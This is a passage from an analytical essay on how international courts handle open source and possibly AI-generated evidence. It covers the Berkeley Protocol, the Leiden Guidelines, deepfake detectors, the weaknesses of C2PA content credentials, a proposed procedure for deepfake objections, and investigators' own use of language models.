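Mock hearings also show how lawyers and judges handle such material before a real case depends on it. The Global Legal Action Network, a group of human rights lawyers, ran one with Bellingcat on whether a court should admit open source evidence. Mochache (2024), a ruling from a mock trial that March, sets out both sides' arguments in a similar dispute. The prosecution wanted to admit six annexes because they corroborated its witnesses. The defence objected that nobody could tell who had prepared the annexes and that they came without certificates. It also cited the ICC's refusal to admit a Facebook post in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba.

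An investigator who had followed the Protocol could have answered the objection about who prepared the annexes, because she would have recorded who collected the material, when and how. But an investigator who knows only the Protocol might not think to obtain the missing certificates, since each court's own rules determine whether they are required. The mock hearings and interviews don't measure whether files collected under the Protocol do better in court than other files.

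### The Leiden Guidelines

For a lawyer who wants to know what judges are likely to ask, the *Leiden Guidelines* (2022) are a better starting point than the Protocol. The guidelines, a project led by Irving and Rewald, cover how courts treat "digitally derived evidence", with particular attention to the ICC, whereas the Protocol mostly covers what investigators do beforehand. The guidelines also cover more than open source information, including phone records that the public cannot obtain.

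After an investigator has verified the video of the market strike, a lawyer preparing it for trial still needs to know whether the person who filmed it can testify and, if not, what else supports it. Irving and Rewald trace judges' preference for testimony from a document's author to the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. They also note that courts have looked for corroboration of videos, photographs and intercepted calls, even though the ICC's rules do not require it. An investigator who knew this from the start might put more effort into finding the person who filmed the strike.

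Like the Protocol, the Leiden Guidelines are not binding, and past decisions offer limited guidance on problems no court has yet faced. The two texts complement each other, and a team with enough time would be sensible to use both.

### Criticisms and replies

The most practical objection to all such standards is that meeting them takes time and money. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, authenticating a file forensically can require the original, platform records, specialist software and an expert witness. A prosecutor's office may be able to pay for this, but a local journalist or a small human rights group often cannot. The paper proposes that courts require more proof when an item is central to the case and less when it is background, and that they consider what the party offering it could realistically have preserved. The Protocol's frequent use of "ideally"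 and "where possible" helps, but investigators still have to pay for storage and staff, so the objection remains partly valid.

Defence teams have a related complaint. One judge interviewed by McDermott and colleagues imagined an organisation that receives 15,000 videos through an evidence-gathering app and passes 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would want to see the other 14,000, which the prosecutor would not have, and might lack the staff to watch them. Civil society groups also tend to collect material with prosecutions in mind. Two other judges said that defence lawyers can search online too and may find material that clears their clients. The researchers doubted that defence teams have the resources to do this as well as prosecutors, and their doubt seems justified.

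Good records at least give the defence something to examine. Karnavas argues in *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence* that such evidence, like nearly all evidence, depends on its foundations. A lawyer can question a file with a documented chain of custody much more effectively than a file without one. She may still need her own expert. McBride cites a case in which the Strasbourg court found a trial unfair partly because the Russian judges had refused to consider a defence expert's submissions.

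Another criticism is that online investigation favours victims whose suffering someone has filmed. One ICC judge contrasted Ukraine, where nearly everyone has a smartphone, with Sudan, where many people are poorer and lack electricity. Torture in detention and sexual violence rarely appear on camera anywhere, and the perpetrators who do appear are more likely to be low-ranking. The Protocol's advice on such gaps helps, but it cannot supply the missing footage. The judge suggested that courts adjust their expectations to each conflict. If they came to regard Ukraine's volume of video as normal, a well-founded case from Sudan could look weak.

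Because the Protocol is so widely cited, courts could start treating it as a test that evidence has to pass. Investigators in war zones often lose originals and metadata through no fault of their own, and a court that insisted on perfect provenance would exclude a lot of genuine material. The ICC has shown little sign of doing this so far. Its judges relied on the Al Hassan videos without formal authentication, and one of the judges interviewed opposed applying "a very technical protocol" to each item when nobody disputes it. A milder version of the problem is more likely. If following the Protocol helps to show that a trial was fair, as McBride expects, a defence lawyer can ask an investigator why she skipped one of its steps. The material would probably stay in evidence, but the judges might give it less weight if a small organisation had no good answer.

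## AI-generated content and the Protocol: from Koenig's 2019 warning to the 2026 consultation

In August 2019, more than a year before the Protocol's launch, Koenig published *Half the Truth is Often a Great Lie*, a short essay on deepfakes and international criminal law. She took the Al-Werfalli videos as her example and asked what would happen if someone had altered them so that he appeared to commit killings that his opponents had carried out. She thought this unlikely in his case, but warned that such a fake could lead to a false conviction and damage trust in journalism, human rights work and the law (Koenig, 2019).

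The deepfakes Koenig described came from two neural networks. One makes an image, the other compares it with real images, and the first uses the feedback to revise its output until it looks convincing. WITNESS's *Deepfakes in the Dock* (2024), an article on preparing the ICC for such material, also covers diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. By then, anyone with an internet connection could make realistic images or audio.

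Koenig considered legal, technical and educational responses. She found existing laws too narrow, citing a British bill that dealt only with pornographic deepfakes. She also repeated the warning of Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist, that no detection method is perfect and that forgers would adapt to any method used. She put more trust in teaching lawyers to check a video's source and content. Bright sunlight in a picture supposedly taken in Sweden at 6 a.m. in December, for example, should raise suspicion. She acknowledged that groups that appear unconnected could plant doctored clips that support one another, but she expected contradictory material to surface in many cases. She thought journalists were at greater risk of being deceived than lawyers because they may have only minutes to judge a video.

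Later writers credit Koenig with a warning about the opposite problem, in which people dismiss genuine footage as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, by Seyed Mohammad Sadegh Dashti of the University of Tehran, is one example. Her remark about lost trust hints at this problem, but her essay is mainly about fakes that people believe. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, whose work she cites, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by denying real evidence once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. Koenig later discussed generative AI's effect on court evidence on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, whose host, Alix Dunn, had sat on the Protocol's editorial committee.

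### What the Protocol contains on AI

The cover of the 2020 advance version is a deepfake satellite image that Ahmed Elgamal made with an AI platform called Playform. The glossary defines artificial intelligence and machine learning but has no entry for deepfakes. The Berkeley Protocol notes in its introduction that people can now manipulate digital data "with relative ease". In the chapter on the investigation process, it warns of bias when investigators analyse data with deep learning or language-processing software.

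The verification guidance has no separate test for AI-generated media. Its forensic check for alterations suits an edited photograph better than a synthetic video, which has no unedited original.

### Three versions of the market video

Three hypothetical versions of the market strike video show how far the existing safeguards reach. In the first, an AI model generated the whole clip and no strike took place. In the second, the strike and the footage are real, but someone used AI to add an aircraft with government markings. In the third, the footage is entirely genuine and the government calls it a deepfake.

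| Check | Wholly synthetic | Genuine, with an added aircraft | Genuine, but denounced as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash value and custody record | Show only that the fake has not changed since collection | Show only that nobody altered the file after collection | Rebut a claim that investigators tampered with it, but not a claim that it was fake when posted |
| Source history | May reveal an account with no link to the town | May lead to an earlier copy without the aircraft | May lead to the person who filmed it and the original file |
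| Metadata | May contradict the caption, but is often missing | May record editing, but is often missing | Supports the video if it survives; its absence proves nothing |
| Geolocation and chronolocation | May expose a street that does not exist or shadows that do not fit | Probably confirm the place and time, which are real | Confirm that the scene fits a real place and time |
| Corroboration | Should be missing where a real strike would have left traces | Supports the strike, but not necessarily the aircraft | Gives the best answer to the accusation |

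Hashing and custody records help least in all three cases because they begin only at collection. Dashti points out that even a wholly synthetic video can have an orderly upload and preservation history.

An investigator's best evidence that a clip is wholly synthetic is likely to come from outside the file. A strike on a crowded market should leave damage visible in satellite images, patients in hospital and probably other videos. If she finds none of these, she has good reason to doubt the clip, though less reason in a place with few phones and no working hospital.

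The added aircraft is harder to catch. Checks of the street, the shadows and the hospital records would find nothing wrong, so an investigator might reasonably conclude that the video was genuine. But those checks don't test the aircraft, which is the detail that connects the strike to the government. She needs separate evidence for it, such as a second video, flight data or weapon fragments. Knowing whether AI was used on the file would not be enough either, since many phones use AI to sharpen ordinary pictures. She has to work out what changed and whether the change affects anything the court needs to decide.

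The main difficulty with the genuine video is that the government can call it a deepfake in one sentence, while a full forensic reply is slow and expensive. Dashti notes that even a failed accusation can delay a trial, and it can also give supporters of the accused a reason to disbelieve the verdict. Still, the European Court of Human Rights had little patience with Russia's unsupported suggestions of fakery in the MH17 litigation, and an investigator with a second video and satellite images would be in a strong position.

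None of the three versions covers staged events. A real recording of actors, such as the "Syrian Hero Boy" clip, contains no synthetic content to detect.

### Detectors

A detector is a program, usually an AI model, that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Such tools are in demand. The initiative described in Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* had received suspected audio fakes from Sudan, Nigeria, Venezuela, India and Mexico, and other suspect material from conflict zones.

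Dashti cites three weaknesses of detectors identified by Anne Hausknecht, one of the researchers who interviewed the ICC's judges. A detector's training examples may not resemble the file in question, developers have not agreed on the score at which a file should count as fake, and results become less certain on unfamiliar material. All three matter for footage of atrocities, which is often blurred, noisy and in a language other than English. Compression by a social media platform can also cause a detector to flag a genuine video as fake.

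Dashti gives no error rates for conflict footage, and a detector's score means little without them. In an invented example, a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos. An investigator runs it on 1,000 videos, of which 20 are fake. It flags 18 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine videos, so only 27 per cent of the 67 flagged videos are fake. It misses the other two fakes. The detector might still help her decide which videos to examine first, but a flag would be a poor basis for telling a court that a particular video was fake, and a clean result would not prove that a video was real.

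Dashti therefore proposes that judges ask which file the expert tested, which version of the tool and what threshold the expert used, and how often the tool errs on comparable footage. These are sensible questions, and a future edition of the Protocol could tell investigators to record the answers when they run the test.

### Content credentials

Under C2PA, an industry standard named after the coalition behind it, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with a program called a validator. If the system worked as intended, it would cover the period between filming and collection, which the Protocol's hashes miss.

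Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, advise against relying on it for legal evidence yet. Their team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, analysed the specifications and tested products that use them. They concluded that C2PA does not meet its own security claims, and they gave concrete examples:

- A Nikon camera had signed an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but one widely used validator went on reporting the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
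- The researchers changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator displayed the false location without any warning.
- They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and validators showed the new date as if nothing had happened.
- A signed image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

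The last example is a particular problem for international courts. Some of the photographs in the MH17 case were more than eight years old when the judges in The Hague gave their verdict. The false location and date are just as serious for an investigator, who usually has to prove place and time first. The designers can fix such faults, and Golaszewski and colleagues report that some of their suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 of the specification and in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

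Another limit, which better engineering would not remove, is that a sound credential shows where a file came from and how it changed, but not whether the event was staged. A camera can sign a recording of a massacre whether the massacre was real or staged.

Credentials could also harm witnesses who lack them. In a talk summarised in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, warned that if courts get used to footage from $9,000 cameras with credentials, they may become suspicious of footage from ordinary phones. People who already struggle to be believed would suffer most. The technology has reached phones, including the Pixel, but a trader filming a strike on a market is unlikely to own a model that has it. The best rule for now is probably Dashti's, under which investigators keep any credential they find and courts ordinarily draw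 no conclusion from a missing one.

### A procedure for deepfake objections

No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed claim that an exhibit is AI-generated. Dashti proposes a three-stage procedure for such claims. First, the party offering a video explains where it came from, how it was collected and preserved, and any known use of AI on it. A party that suspects a fake then has to give a specific reason. Finally, if the reason is good enough, the judges choose a proportionate response, such as ordering disclosure, hearing an expert, looking for corroboration, giving the video less weight or, exceptionally, excluding it.

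To get past the second stage with the market video, a defence lawyer would need to do more than say that AI can now produce such scenes. Showing that two copies were circulating and that the aircraft appeared in only one would be enough.

The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the prosecutor to prove guilt and forbids placing "any onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti argues that the second stage does not shift this burden, because the defence has to give a reason for doubt but need not prove that the video is fake. If the reason is inadequate, the defence loses only the closer review. It can still cross-examine witnesses and argue that the video deserves little weight, and the prosecutor still has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor who challenges a defence video must also give a reason. Dashti compares this requirement to an existing ICC rule under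 which the defence must give notice of an alibi but does not have to prove innocence.

This seems legally right, but the comparison with an alibi is weaker than it looks. An accused person knows where he was on the day of the crime but may know nothing about how an anonymous account obtained a video, while the prosecutor holds the original download and the collection notes. Dashti recognises this imbalance and wants judges to consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague. He also accepts that demanding an expert report at the second stage would come close to what the Statute forbids. The fairness of the procedure in practice would depend heavily on how readily judges ordered that disclosure.

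The ICC judges' habit of deferring decisions on admissibility could also cause trouble, because by the end of a trial it may be too late to obtain an original file or call an expert. Dashti's procedure needs no new rules, which should appeal to the judges who told McDermott and colleagues that they wanted none. But it would require judges to deal with serious objections earlier.

### Have deepfakes reached the courts?

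Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes, and she has not changed her mind. Faked images are an old problem. Counsel's *Can’t believe your eyes* describes the 1869 fraud trial in New York of William Mumler, a photographer whose portraits seemed to show dead relatives beside his customers. He was acquitted. The committee that proposes changes to the US federal rules of evidence has discussed deepfakes twice a year since late 2023 and has repeatedly declined to adopt a new rule.

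The committee also commissioned a survey of federal judges in January 2026. More than 900 replied, and 98 per cent had not encountered a deepfake challenge, according to Starling Lab. Of the 15 who had, five thought that changes to the rules deserved consideration. Pfefferkorn knew of no lawyer who had knowingly offered a deepfake as evidence, which she attributes partly to the risk of disbarment. The Lab concluded that courtroom deepfakes remain a "theoretical threat". However, parties in American courts have already tried to exploit the liar's dividend by calling damning evidence fake without offering any support, and judges have not been persuaded.

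In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the claimants offered videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected AI in nine of their exhibits, according to the legal technology group EDRM. In two videos the woman's face lacked expression and the footage looped, while a third exhibit seemed to show the same woman in a real conversation. The judge also checked the metadata of one video. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her observation that it listed an iPhone 6 Plus, a model too old to run Apple's own AI features.

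The judge asked the claimants to explain themselves in July 2025 and dismissed their case on 9 September. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that in early November she refused to reconsider. TechSpot also states that lawyers submitted the video, but Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* describes the claimants as representing themselves. Legal Futures' description fits the account of Pfefferkorn, who acknowledges that judges have caught a few people without lawyers trying to use deepfakes.

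The case therefore supports her view that existing methods can work, at least against a crude fake. Kolakowski relied on what she could see, the metadata and a comparison with other footage, all of which the Protocol recommends in some form. The case is much weaker evidence about convincing fakes, and so is the survey, because judges cannot report deepfakes that nobody noticed.

Deepfakes are probably still rare in court, but the figures from American civil courts offer only limited reassurance about the ICC. Pfefferkorn's point about lawyers' duties carries less weight when an anonymous account supplies the video and the prosecutor believes it is real. A government facing war crimes charges also has more to gain from a fake than a party to a housing dispute does, and far more money to spend on one.

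### AI as the investigator's own tool

Investigators also use AI themselves. A language model can translate the 3,000 older posts on the anonymous account, summarise them and pick out those that mention the market. The Protocol requires that either the user or the developer be able to explain such software in court, which is difficult with language models. A developer can describe how it trained a model, but usually cannot fully explain why the model produced a particular sentence. The same request may produce a different answer the next day, and the developer may since have withdrawn the version the investigators used.

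If the rule requires a reason for every output, it comes close to banning language models. It is more workable to read it as requiring the investigator to explain what she used the model for, what she gave it and how she checked the result. She might use it for a rough translation, then have a human translator work from the original post before anyone relied on the translation. She would also keep the model's answer with her usual record of the tool, which would satisfy the Protocol's existing rules on documentation. These records would not fully answer a defence lawyer's questions about the posts the model did not select, so she should also have someone read a sample of those.

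Researchers have hardly measured how often AI systems invent things, or "hallucinate", in open source investigations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one had measured it from start to finish in a system built for open source intelligence. That system, which looked up documents before answering, hallucinated at a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If 4 per cent of 1,000 summaries contained an invention, an investigator would have 40 false summaries and no easy way to identify them.

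Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. One study in the review found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72 per cent for human experts. Another study gave language models work closer to an analyst's real job, including sorting reports and describing attackers, and none reached an acceptable standard on the harder parts. Newer models would very likely do better on both, but Palmieri and colleagues found no shared benchmark for measuring by how much. Nobody had tested the systems that choose their own tools against an opponent trying to mislead them, as war crimes investigators have to expect opponents to do.

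The review mostly covers cybersecurity, and its compilers selected the studies by expert judgement, so its findings may not apply exactly to human rights work. Its main recommendation is that models should help collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting, which is still close to the Protocol's approach.

Commercial models also raise a confidentiality concern, because an investigator who uses one over the internet sends her questions, and perhaps a witness's name, to an outside company's computers. Some of the studies recommend running a model on the organisation's own machines, which is safer but requires equipment and staff that a small human rights group may not have.

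### The 2026 consultation

In November 2026, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and InterJust, an international justice organisation, were collecting views on the Protocol in cooperation with OHCHR. Their *Call for Feedback* asks who uses the Protocol, how they apply it, where it falls short and what has changed since 2020. It describes generative AI as part of many investigators' daily work, and asks people who use AI in their investigations where they most need guidance.

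The organisers say that the answers will "inform future guidance". Their introduction to the form does not promise a revised edition or give a timetable, and the guidance could equally be a separate supplement on AI. A supplement would be easier to update as detectors, credentials and models change, and it would preserve the drafters' decision to keep particular tools out of the main text. But the explainability rule and the verification advice are in the main text, so clarifying what they require of AI would probably mean amending it.
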